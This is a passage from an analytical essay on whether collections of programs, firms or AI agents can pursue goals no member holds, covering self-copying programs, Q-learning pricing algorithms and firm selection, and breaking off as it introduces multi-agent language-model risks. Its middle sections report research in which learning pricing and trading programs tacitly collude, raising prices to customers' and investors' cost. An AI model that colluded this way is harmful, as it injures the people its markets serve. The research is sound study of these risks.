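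Ordinary computers copy files so accurately that the threshold hardly restricts how long a self-copying program can be. But that accuracy also removes variation, so Slammer could keep its 376 bytes intact through any number of generations but could not improve. Tierra's system had to add errors deliberately, at least at first. Ray found that once parasites had evolved, their inexact copying moved pieces of code between programs, and evolution could then continue without added mutation.

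### Reach and adaptation

Slammer did harm because thousands of organisations depended on the machines and links it filled. The programs in Tierra and the random soups harmed nobody because they could act only on simulated memory. Someone could end either experiment by turning off the computer, and no program in it could detect or prevent that.

All of these replicators could continue after their trigger was gone. Within about a minute, more than a hundred other machines were spreading Slammer, so the first infected machine would no longer have been needed. In a newly filled Tierra, most programs reproduced only once before the system deleted them, yet the population continued. As with the overloaded cloud service, this persistence meets only one part of the definition of network-level agency.

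These programs lack the other part, a goal that belongs to the whole. Slammer's copies all did the same thing, but they competed for the same links and slowed one another down. Tierra's hosts and parasites worked against each other. The social programs came closest to acting as a group, because each passed control to its neighbour and none could reproduce alone. Selection still favoured any program that could exploit the arrangement, and the 27-instruction cheaters invaded it.

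Tierra's parasites adapted to a countermeasure, which neither Slammer nor the overloaded servers at Amazon could do. They adapted only after the defence existed, through variants that arose independently of it. An agent that could plan might prepare for a defence before meeting it, or give up an immediate advantage for a larger one later. Replication and adaptation do not require planning, and these experiments are good evidence that both can occur without any intelligence in the components. The experiments provide no evidence that planning emerges from these processes.

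A self-copying program would be far more dangerous if it combined Slammer's reach with the adaptability of Tierra's parasites. Ray doubted this could happen mainly because random changes nearly always break real machine code. The Z80 experiment weakens that argument, because replicators arose and improved using a real processor's instructions. But its programs were only 16 bytes long, and the simulation redirected every invalid memory address to a valid one, so mistakes that might have crashed a program on a real computer did not crash these.

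## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Unlike the individual programs in Tierra, some pricing programs learn by trying out prices, recording the profits and increasingly repeating the profitable ones. In simulations, two such programs often settle on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody has told them to and they exchange no messages. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, but they disagree about whether the programs have learned a strategy for keeping prices high or have failed to learn how to compete.

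### How Q-learning works

Most of the research uses Q-learning, a method that stores what the program has learned in a table. Each row is a situation, here the prices that the program and its rival charged last time, and each column is a price the program could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave each program 15 possible prices, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. After each period, the rule that Calvano and colleagues used changes one cell and leaves the rest alone:

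$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here s is the situation, a is the price charged, π is the profit it earned, and s′ is the new situation. The learning rate α is the weight given to new evidence, and δ is the present value of a unit of profit earned one period later. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. Suppose that a cell holds 5.0, the price earns a profit of 0.3, and the highest value in the row for s′ is 5.2. The new evidence is 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24, so the cell rises to about 5.04.

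The program sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always charged the price with the highest estimate, it might never find a better one. At first every choice is random, and the share of random choices then shrinks steadily. In the main experiment, that share was one half after about 173,000 periods and below 2% after a million.

A pricing algorithm that learns is closer to intelligence than anything in the earlier cases, because each of its estimates is a prediction of how a price will affect a goal. But it has no model of its rival or its customers.

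### The simulated market

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If each sets its best price given the other's, both charge a competitive price of about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per period. If they form a cartel to maximise their joint profit, both charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338. But if one firm charges the cartel price and the other the competitive price, the firm with the lower price earns 0.368 and the other only 0.118, according to *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022). Both firms therefore earn more when both keep prices high, but each can earn still more by undercutting the other.

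Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the gap between competitive profit (N) and cartel profit (M) the programs closed:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, each run 1,000 times, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%, which puts each firm's profit about 44% above the competitive level. The gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

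The programs competed more when the researchers lowered the value of future profit so that later retaliation hardly mattered. At δ = 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest price on the list would by itself produce a gain of about 12%. Programs without a memory of past prices also made only modest gains.

### What happened after a price cut

Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to undercut the other for a single period, then let both continue. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both prices had returned to their earlier levels after five to seven periods. From a common resting price of 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut lowered the undercutting program's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more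 than 95% of runs.

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing whoever undercuts. Calvano and colleagues concluded that their programs had learned to do this. After a small price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. The researchers thought this would be hard to explain if prices were simply returning to a stable level.

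Learning took about 850,000 periods on average with mid-range settings. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a paper on deep learning, points out that this is more than three years at 30 price changes an hour, the most that Amazon's software interface allowed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) gives one change an hour as the average in a real market, and at that rate a million periods would take 114 years.

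Firms could train their programs in advance, since a simulated run takes seconds. But much of what a program learns is useful only with the partner it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The newly paired programs then adapted to each other and recovered most of the lost gain in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

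### Strategy or poor learning?

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023) that high prices alone do not prove that the programs have a strategy. They simulated two sellers of an identical product that cost 1 and that customers would buy for up to 2. The programs had no memory, so they could not punish each other. Programs that explored at random almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Other programs started with estimates of profit that were far too high for every price. They always charged the price with the highest remaining estimate, so they switched when a price's estimate fell below another's. These programs settled well above cost and missed the profit they could have made by undercutting. Calvano and colleagues call this "spurious" collusion, and maintain that the collusion between their 2020 programs, which explored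 at random, was genuine.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that bought and sold a storable good, with battery operators as the application. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than too much sophistication, and that a regulator could correct the problem by intervening while the programs learn.

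Den Boer and colleagues analyzed the 2020 algorithm by allowing it only two prices, the competitive one and the cartel one. Each program then has 16 possible strategies, so the researchers could check every pair. One strategy that rewards and punishes is to charge the high price if both programs charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. Both programs ended up using it in 41% of 1,000 runs. In about 2%, they used a harsher version that never returns to the high price after either program charges the low one, and in 4% they always charged the low price. The remaining 53% ended with combinations in which at least one program could have done better, so a reward-and-punishment equilibrium could not explain any high prices in those runs.

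The two-price version also shows why learning is so slow. A program earns very little when it alone charges the high price, so its estimate for that price falls. The estimate rises only if both programs try the high price at about the same time, which at first happens only by chance. In this experiment, the forgiving strategy became stable after about 12,300 periods, when both programs randomly chose the high price in about 2% of periods. By period 40,000, that share was below 0.01%. Once both estimates favour the high price, both programs charge it, and the resulting profits keep the estimates high through positive feedback. Ending the random phase sooner does not solve the problem, because when exploration faded ten times as fast, the share of runs that ended in either of the punishing strategies fell from 46% to 16%.

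The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. The competitors also have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time, although the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better. The researchers argue that this much coordination suggests an explicit cartel agreement. These findings are a good reason to doubt that Q-learning itself is about to rig markets, but they are weaker evidence about faster methods.

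A small improvement in how the programs learn can also remove the high prices. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which programs reached competitive prices when they also estimated what they would have earned at other prices. Calvano and colleagues reply that such programs need information about the market in advance, and that genuine collusion still emerges among them when it is feasible.

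### Testing the punishment

In the most thorough test so far, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 2020 market, switched the learning off and examined the finished tables. Prices were about a fifth above the competitive level, and a forced price cut produced the familiar drop and return.

A forced price increase produced the same reaction. When one program raised its price to the cartel level, the other usually cut its own from 1.78 to about 1.51, and then both returned to their earlier prices. It is not obvious why a rule meant to deter undercutting would respond to an increase this way. Epivent and Lambin had already reported the same finding, as Calvano and colleagues knew. Calvano and colleagues call it puzzling but still count the behaviour as genuine collusion, because even textbook punishment strategies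 can respond to price rises.

With learning turned off, each pair of prices determines the next pair, so the researchers could trace the path from all 225 starting points. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every path ended in the same place. In those markets, prices return to that place after any disturbance. The extra dip after a small price cut is therefore weaker evidence of punishment than it seemed, because prices may just happen to pass through low levels on their way back.

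Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the most profitable plan against each program. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, in line with the 2020 result, but the best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who saw very little scope for exploiting their programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the earlier check, which covered one departure at a time from the settled prices, whereas the best plan can keep departing. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the gain was still 10.4%. The high prices last because neither program ever tries the more profitable plan.

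The researchers also matched the programs against a hand-written opponent that charged a high price until it was undercut, then a low price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it and permanently triggered the low price. The programs' tables were large enough to hold a better strategy, since the researchers could write working punishment rules by hand into tables of the same size.

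This is strong evidence against deliberate deterrence in these programs, but it does not extend to more capable ones. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that more advanced algorithms, in some runs, learned collusive prices much faster, with each program's strategy a best response to the other's. But in *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, so better algorithms might lower prices instead of keeping them high. Whether added intelligence helps customers seems to depend on what the programs can learn and which competitors they face.

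### "Artificial stupidity" in financial markets

Traders sometimes know more than others about what an asset is worth. The more they trade on this knowledge, the more the price reflects it and the less profit remains. Informed traders as a group therefore earn more if they all hold back, though each could gain by trading more. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated this situation with programs that learn by trial and error. The programs earned more than they would have by competing, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

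When there is little random trading by others, the programs sustain these profits with price triggers. They trade cautiously until a price move suggests that one of them has stopped doing so, and then trade aggressively as punishment. When there is a lot of random trading, such price moves are hard to interpret. The programs still trade cautiously, but because of a shared learning error that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". In a presentation, Goldstein (2026) describes the error as "over-pruning", meaning that the programs discard options too readily.

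The Q-learning rule shows how this can happen. Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average, cautious trading earns 8, and a program has estimated both correctly. For simplicity, this example ignores future profits and uses a learning rate of 0.15.

1. An aggressive trade has bad luck and loses 10. Its estimate falls to 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 7.
2. Cautious trading now has the higher estimate, 8, so the program switches to it.
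3. The rule updates only the action taken, so the estimate for aggressive trading stays at 7, although the true average is still 10.
4. Cautious trades also have bad luck, but they put less at stake, so their estimate moves less. The program also keeps making them, so later results correct it.
5. As random exploration fades, the program has fewer and fewer chances to discover its mistake.

Good luck does not cancel this out, because the program keeps choosing an action that luck has made look too profitable, and the results soon correct the error, but it stops choosing one that luck has made look too unprofitable, so that error remains.

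A single program with this bias would lose business to rivals that traded more aggressively. But if all the informed traders use similar algorithms, they share the bias and trade cautiously. Cautious trading then earns more than it would in a competitive market, so the results appear to confirm the bias. "In the long run, it's good for them," Goldstein told Fortune (2025). Other investors are worse off, because prices carry less information and trades move prices more.

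The harm in a noisy market comes from a lack of intelligence, since a program that kept testing aggressive trades would find them profitable. In Wharton's interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, the researchers say that this form of collusion arises when the programs' learning capacity is low compared with the complexity of the market. But better learning would not reliably prevent the harm, because programs that can read the signals may keep one another just as cautious by threat of retaliation. Goldstein's presentation also describes newer simulations in which programs that plan ahead buy together to create a bubble and then sell together, causing a crash-like reversal. In that case the danger increases with the programs' ability to plan. All these results come from simulated markets and don't show how common such programs are in real ones.

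In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction in terms. This objection matters for the law, which mainly targets agreements between competitors, but it matters less to an investor who gets a worse price either way.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and three other economists studied its effect on competition, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites their work as evidence of algorithmic collusion. Den Boer and colleagues also mention reports of raised prices on Amazon and the online platform Bol.com.

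Calvano and colleagues accept these field studies as evidence that pricing algorithms may raise prices, but note that such studies typically cannot identify how. Firms seldom disclose what software they use, so an economist who sees prices rise can't easily tell whether the programs learned to punish, learned badly or followed a fixed rule. Fixed rules can be enough, since the two bookshops on Amazon produced a far larger increase with one multiplication each. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that there is little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in actual pricing. The petrol station data are therefore better evidence that automated pricing can harm customers than evidence of what the programs had learned.

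Market data also show only the prices the programs settled on, not what they would have done after a price cut. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a court or competition authority could demand the software and test it in a simulation of the industry, which is not possible with human suspects.

### A failure that nobody notices

Learned high prices harm customers without causing a breakdown. In the simulated market this harm is limited, because above the cartel price the firms would lose more from departing customers than they gained from the rest. A price a fifth above the competitive level would still cost customers a great deal if it became common, without tripping a relay or setting off an alarm. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon had automated their pricing, according to a study that Calvano and colleagues cite, though many of those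 programs may have followed simple rules.

Two programs can charge high prices for as long as customers keep buying, so the process is not self-limiting. The programs reached these prices through random experiments, and the prices last partly because the experiments have ended. Positive feedback helped establish the high prices, but negative feedback maintains them by returning prices to that level after a disturbance.

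A program that cuts its price usually loses money, because its rival's price falls too. This penalty can discourage a firm that briefly tests a lower price, even if the penalty isn't deliberate. Nothing in the blackout or the cloud outage penalised a part for behaving differently.

Countermeasures work only partly if the programs are still learning. When Calvano and colleagues had an extra competitor enter and leave the market at random, the gain fell to just under 60%, still far above the competitive level. Replacing one program in a pair reduced the gain further, but the new pair recovered most of it. Unlike Tierra's parasites, each of these programs can change its behavior while it runs, so a regulator who breaks up one pair may have to do it again.

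Only the individual programs adapt in this way, not the pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested programs with learning off and found that new partners wiped out 80% of the price increase. Network-level agency would require the high prices to survive the replacement of a member, and they did not. When learning is on, high prices can return after a replacement, but only because each program again adjusts its prices to increase its own profit, as its designers intended. Neither program's table represents their joint profit, and each program would undercut the other if its estimates favoured doing so.

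## Firms under market selection

Companies survive the replacement of their members much better than pairs of pricing programs do. A company may replace all its staff, directors and shareholders over a few decades and still sell the same product under the same name. To have network-level agency, a company would also need a goal of its own, possibly one that nobody in it holds. Competition might give companies such a goal if it removes those that pursue the wrong things and lets the others spread.

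### Routines, inertia and slow machines

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated a firm's routines as its inherited traits. A routine is a settled way of doing something, such as setting prices, hiring staff or deciding how much to spend on research. Firms keep most of their routines from year to year, partly because nobody could write them all down. Firms with profitable routines grow, so a larger share of the industry's business comes to follow those routines, even if no manager knows why they work. Firms that do badly look for new routines, sometimes by imitating a rival.

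The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman began applying ecology to organisations in 1977. They argued that organisations can seldom change their core features as fast as their surroundings change, so an industry changes mainly because some organisations fail and different ones replace them. They later added that selection favours this rigidity, since customers and lenders prefer an organisation that behaves consistently.

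In *Dude you broke the Future*, a December 2017 talk, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" artificial intelligences. He compared employees to the cells of a body, because a company can replace any of them, including a chief executive who damages it. Companies have different overt goals, such as making cars or selling insurance, but Stross thinks they all share the implicit goal of bringing in revenue. Those that fail go bust or a larger company acquires them. Most of the time they earn revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes they try to change the law or their surroundings so that they get revenue anyway.

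Stross says that revenue is as vital to a company as breathing is to a mammal. This comparison describes companies' behavior well, but it doesn't establish that selection gave them a goal of their own. A condition of survival is not automatically a goal: people have to breathe, but few consider breathing their purpose. Many people in a company also want it to make money, especially managers whose pay depends on the share price, and their motives could explain the same behavior.

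### The Price equation

How much selection can change firms depends on quantities that the Price equation separates. The population geneticist George Price published it in 1970, and it applies to anything that leaves successors:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(v, z) + \mathrm{E}(v\,\Delta z)$$

Here z is a firm's score on some trait, such as an index of its productivity, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the average score from one generation to the next. The firm's relative fitness, v, is the number of successors it leaves (including itself, if it survives) divided by the average number for all firms. Δz is the average score of a firm's successors minus its own score.

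Cov(v, z), the covariance of fitness with the trait, measures selection. It is positive if high-scoring firms leave more successors, and zero if the score makes no difference. E(vΔz) measures transmission. It is the average change in the trait from a firm to its successors, weighted by how many successors the firm leaves. It is zero if copying is perfect. If the successors of high-scoring firms tend to be closer to average, it is negative and cancels part of the selection.

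Animal breeders use a simpler equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the selected parents exceed the average, h² is the share of that difference that their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting rise in the average. If firms score 100 on average, the survivors average 110, and new firms inherit only a tenth of the survivors' 10-point advantage, the new firms average 101. In the Price equation, selection adds 10 points and transmission subtracts 9.

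Gains of one point a generation can add up to a large improvement in livestock because genes pass each gain on unchanged. Firms may not retain their gains this way. Suppose each new generation of firms falls nine-tenths of the way back from the survivors' average to the industry norm of 100. If selection again lifts the survivors 10 points above their generation's average, from 101 to 111, their successors average 101.1. The next generation averages 101.11. However long selection continues, the total gain never exceeds about 1.1 points.

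The ceiling in this calculation is S × h²/(1 − h²), from the same kind of series as Roe's feedback formula. If new firms kept nine-tenths of the difference instead of one-tenth, the ceiling would be 90 points. Accurate copying therefore matters much more than harsh competition, since doubling S only doubles the ceiling.

### Why selection builds so little in firms

The best-known argument against corporate evolution is *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. He was answering the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on characteristics. He thought the useful question was how much selection there is, and he used a short form of the Price equation, without the transmission term, to argue that there is very little among firms.

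A firm occasionally spins off another, but much of its character comes from a few key people, who can't be copied into the new firm. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can build on at most about four generations of success, because traits from earlier generations have been lost. DNA, by contrast, has about one copying error per hundred million bases in each generation. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene that gives a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread. Another gene that depends on it can then spread too, and complex organs evolve through many such steps.

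Firms have not existed long enough to go through 768 generations. Stross estimates that a typical S&P 500 company lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts under 20 today. Even at 20 years per generation, 768 generations would take about 15,000 years.

Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent firms go bankrupt, which leaves the surviving firms better than average. But stars are filtered in the same way, since those that burn out early are missing from the night sky. The surviving stars don't pass their long lives on to new stars, so nobody expects a star to contain intricate machinery for keeping itself burning.

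He also compares how much information each process supplies. If half of all firms fail in a generation, survival provides at most one bit, enough to choose between two equally common designs. In firms, a design that depends on a thousand such choices has to come from people thinking about it. Mutations in biology are random, and selection accounts for nearly all of the resulting design, but in business people propose elaborate designs and bankruptcy only removes some of them.

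The argument about complex design is convincing, but selection can be dangerous without producing complex designs. A commenter on the essay imagined tiny self-copying machines that stop only when a separate brake switches them off. A single mutation that disabled the brake would be enough to cause exponential growth. Similarly, a firm that finds a cheap way to make outsiders bear its costs may displace more careful rivals in a single round of selection, without a long history of improvement.

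Firms can copy successful ideas from one another without reproducing. Yudkowsky notes in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that a business earning 20% on its investment quickly attracts money and imitators, whereas a gene has to spread through its carriers' offspring. So a routine may spread through an industry within one generation of firms, and selection among routines could be faster than selection among firms. However, imitation usually requires people to notice what works and decide to copy it. Studies cited by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* also found that knowledge of new technologies took years to spread among firms making related products.

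### Bankruptcy as a slow check

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher and essayist, agrees that firms vary and undergo selection but can't replicate. Branwen's main evidence, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, is that large differences in efficiency between firms last for years, yet we don't see the best firm clone itself, take over one industry after another and then lose to an even better descendant. A division that leaves a successful company may have none of its parent's qualities.

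Branwen still sees a role for selection. But a business owner whose only feedback was whether the firm went bankrupt years later would have a single bit of information about perhaps billions of decisions. Nobody could tell whether the cause was the accountant, the location or a change in the law. Firms therefore use faster signals, such as the number of daily users, and people or software inside the firm learn from those.

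Signals that arrive faster than bankruptcy may be misleading. A company can gain users every month while losing money on each one, and managers may be rewarding the wrong thing. Bankruptcy is slow and wasteful, but it depends on whether the company can pay its bills. Branwen describes bankruptcy as an outer check on the inner learning.

A team at DeepMind built something similar when it trained programs to play capture the flag in a video game. Each program learned quickly from points scored during a match. After each set of matches, the system compared 30 programs by whether they had won and replaced weak ones with altered copies of better ones. The copying also changed the weight each program gave to different kinds of points, so programs that collected points without winning tended to disappear.

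The outer check works less well for companies because it can't copy the successful ones. Branwen expects it to maintain a minimum standard, with perhaps modest improvement over time. Even that standard may take decades to enforce, as the long decline of the retailer Sears shows. The check also misses harm that never reaches the company's accounts, so a firm can pollute a river and still survive if it sells at a profit.

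### What the productivity figures measure

Economists have measured part of this process by asking where productivity growth comes from. Foster and colleagues used census records of American factories from 1977 to 1987. They measured output relative to labour, equipment, buildings and materials together, and the average industry improved by about 10% over the decade. Their preferred formula divides an industry's growth into five terms:

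$$\begin{aligned}\Delta P ={}& \sum_{C} s_0\,\Delta p + \sum_{C}(p_0 - P_0)\,\Delta s + \sum_{C}\Delta p\,\Delta s \\ &+ \sum_{N} s_1(p_1 - P_0) - \sum_{X} s_0(p_0 - P_0)\end{aligned}$$

P is the industry's productivity, p is a plant's productivity and s is the plant's share of output. 0 marks the starting year and 1 the final year. C is for plants that continue throughout, N for new plants and X for plants that close. The table combines the terms for new and closed plants, and also gives results from an alternative method that averages the shares and productivity levels of the two years.

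| Source of growth | Starting-year method | Averaging method |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing plants improve | 48% | 65% |
| Share moves to plants that were already better | −8% | 10% |
| Plants improve and gain share together | 34% | divided between the rows above |
| New plants replace closed ones | 26% | 25% |

Measurement errors explain part of the difference. If the records overstate a plant's final output, the plant appears to have both improved and grown, which inflates the 34%. Averaging reduces this problem but mixes improvement inside plants with shifts between them. The contribution of new and closed plants is almost the same with or without averaging.

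The formula is closely related to the Price equation. If a plant's fitness is the growth of its share, the selection term is the shift in share towards plants that were already better, plus the effect of closures. The transmission term includes all improvement inside plants, even the part that coincides with their growth. By the starting-year method, the plants that began ahead did not on balance take share from the other survivors.

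New plants are harder to fit into the Price equation, because it assumes that every member of the new generation has a parent. The census shows that a plant opened but not whose routines it copied, so it does not measure what new plants inherit. The records do provide good evidence that plants vary in productivity, that productive plants tend to stay productive, and that low productivity helps predict closure.

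Entry and exit matter more over longer periods. New plants had only about 1% of employment after one year, but 26% after ten. Foster and colleagues also found that entry and exit accounted for most of the growth in the service industries they studied. The same three economists report in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth* that virtually all of the productivity growth in American shops during the 1990s came from more productive new outlets displacing much less productive ones.

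Much of that replacement took place inside firms. Foster and Haltiwanger (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, traced a disproportionate share of it to large national chains opening outlets while independent shops closed. Opening outlets is probably the closest a firm comes to cloning itself, since a chain can give every new shop the same suppliers, software and training. Branwen's claim that companies cannot replicate may hold for whole companies, but it is too broad if it includes outlets. Managers also do this copying deliberately, so chains are a poor example of evolution without intelligence.

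Later work on the whole economy gives selection between firms a smaller role. *How Destructive is Innovation?* (2019) used records of all American private businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. Too few firms gained or lost a large share of their jobs for growth to have come mainly from new and growing firms taking business from others. Most growth seemed to come from existing firms, mainly through improvements to their own products. The researchers inferred this from employment because they did not observe the innovations directly.

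In *The Reallocation Myth*, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Pete Klenow give the example of a retailer that upgrades an existing shop instead of opening a new one to drive out a competitor. Gita Gopinath, in *Jackson Hole Discussion 2017*, summarises their estimate that creative destruction and reallocation account for at most 25% of American productivity growth. The share may be larger elsewhere or at other times. In *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth*, Asturias, Hur and colleagues (2015) found that the entry and exit of factories in Chile and South Korea contributed more to productivity growth when the economy was growing fast.

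These studies are fairly strong evidence that productivity rises mainly because individual firms improve, at least in the United States. They can't rule out selection among routines, because a firm that imitates a rival appears in the data as a firm that improved. Productivity is also only one trait, and a similar study of how firms treat outsiders would be more relevant to whether competition spreads harmful behaviour.

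### Group agency by design

Even without selection, a firm can reach conclusions that none of its members holds. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit develop this point in *Group Agency* (2011). They count something as an agent if it has beliefs about its surroundings and goals for them, and acts on those beliefs to achieve those goals. An organisation can meet this standard, but it has to keep its judgements consistent to act sensibly, and majority voting does not ensure that they are.

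Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells an example of Pettit's in which three employees consider a pay sacrifice. Suppose that the money would buy a safety device, and that they all agree to accept the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable:

| Employee | Serious danger? | Device works? | Loss bearable? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
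| Ana | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cara | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Ana, Ben and Cara unanimously reject the proposal if they vote on it directly, but the group accepts it if they vote on the three conditions and let the results decide. In the second case, the group acts on a conclusion that each of them rejects, although nobody made a mistake in reasoning.

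The group can avoid this by voting only on the proposal, but then its decision contradicts its stated reasons. That becomes awkward when the votes are months apart. A board that has already declared the danger serious and the device effective has to take those declarations into account when it considers the pay sacrifice, even if its membership has changed.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that a different voting rule would not solve the problem. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it allows every consistent combination of individual views, counts members equally and treats every question the same way. An organisation that wants to be consistent must give up one of these conditions, for example by letting votes on the reasons settle the conclusion. Its judgement on a question may then differ from what its members think.

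Critics reply that people do not always vote sincerely. Ana opposes the pay sacrifice, so she could vote that the danger is not serious. Only Cara would then vote yes on that condition, and the group would reject the proposal. If members care mostly about the outcome, such tactics can make the group's conclusion match what they want. This weakens the example for a three-person workplace, but insincere voting may matter less in a large company where people in different departments supply the reasons and none of them knows what the final decision will be.

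The vote also concerns a judgement, and a lasting goal requires more than a judgement. A company's constitution can supply some of what is missing by committing successive boards to a stated purpose. Stross quotes an eighteenth-century legal definition of a corporation that includes "perpetual succession", so corporations were legally designed to outlast their members. In 1844, Britain began allowing anyone to register a company for a fee. A firm may well have a goal that outlasts its members, but people wrote the rules that preserve the goal, and other people have to use their intelligence to pursue it.

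### Firms run by software

Yudkowsky's argument depends on how hard it is to copy a firm made of people. *The UFAI among us*, a forum post that also compares corporations to artificial intelligence, calls corporations poor designs because information moves down their hierarchies well but up them badly. Software might remove both limitations. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* considers automating corporations themselves as well as their workers, and Andrew Critch has since described a catastrophe scenario based on automated firms.

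Yudkowsky lists seven conditions that together produce enough selection to build complex adaptations. The judgements in this table are rough, because fully automated firms do not yet provide data on any of them:

| Condition | Firms run by people | Firms run by copyable software |
|---|---|---|
| They replicate | Rarely | Easily, if someone provides money and computers |
| Their traits vary substantially | Yes | Only if someone or something changes the copies |
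| They differ substantially in reproduction | More in growth than in offspring | Probably |
| Traits stay linked to reproduction | Only while the market stays similar | Uncertain for the same reason |
| Copies remain accurate over many generations | No | Yes for the software |
| New members often make up a large share | Over a decade, perhaps | Possibly within days |
| All this continues for many generations | No | Possibly |

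Exact copying would remove the ceiling in the earlier calculation, since a new firm could inherit the whole difference, and the error rate in copying software is far below the error threshold. But exact copying also removes variation, as it did for Slammer. Yudkowsky makes this point about self-copying nanomachines. If designers encrypt the instructions so that one changed bit scrambles everything, copying errors can't produce slightly better descendants. An uncorrected fault elsewhere in the machine might still pass to its offspring, but if it shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, selection would favor it only very weakly.

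A company's owners would have little reason to freeze its software in this way, because they would want to improve it. Branwen notes that developers already improve programs by repeatedly copying and adjusting them. The variations would then come from engineers or from other programs that predict what will work. This process could be much faster than biological evolution, but its extra speed would come from intelligence.

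A firm also has assets that are harder to duplicate than its software, such as customers' trust, licences and land. Two copies of an airline's management program can't both use the same landing slot. If one owner runs all the copies, that owner can decide which to keep, as a retail chain's head office does with its shops. Market selection would have more influence if many owners kept whichever copies earned the most, or if the firms controlled the money that paid for their own copying. Software removes Yudkowsky's objection about accuracy, and perhaps the one about time, but whether it meets all seven conditions depends on ownership and on how much the copies differ.

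### Harm and countermeasures

Competition harms some people even when it works well. Foster and colleagues cite estimates that more than one in ten American jobs disappears in a typical year, although a similar number of new ones appear. The losses fall on particular workers and owners, and the new jobs may go to others.

The danger is more serious when firms can save money by harming outsiders. Suppose dumping waste in a river saves a factory 3% of its costs. If it passes the saving on to customers, careful competitors may have to copy it or lose business. The practice can then continue after the manager who introduced it retires, because any factory that stops alone loses money. Nothing in this process limits the dumping unless the damage reaches the factories or their customers.

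A law that binds all the factories can end the dumping, and bankruptcy can then help enforce it if the fines are high enough. But unlike relays, overloaded servers and Tierra's parasites, firms have lawyers who can read a proposed law, predict its effects, and lobby against it or find a way round it before it takes effect. This ability makes firms harder to control than any of those systems, and it depends on the intelligence of the people in them.

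A firm can reasonably count as an agent, with goals that persist while its members change. An industry usually can't, because its firms compete for business and no common procedure settles what they should do. A cartel has such a procedure, which is one reason competition authorities look for meetings and messages between firms. Governments can change the procedures inside a firm, for example by giving a safety officer the power to stop production or by making directors personally liable.

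## Populations of language-model agents

People write rules that keep a company's goal in place when its staff change, but groups of language-model agents often have no such rules. A language-model agent is a program that describes its situation to a large language model in words and acts on the model's reply. It can predict, at least roughly, how an action will affect a goal, so it has some intelligence, unlike a relay or a self-copying program. The harder question is whether a group of these agents can do something that none of them is aiming at.

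### Four risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail, four of which are relevant to this question.

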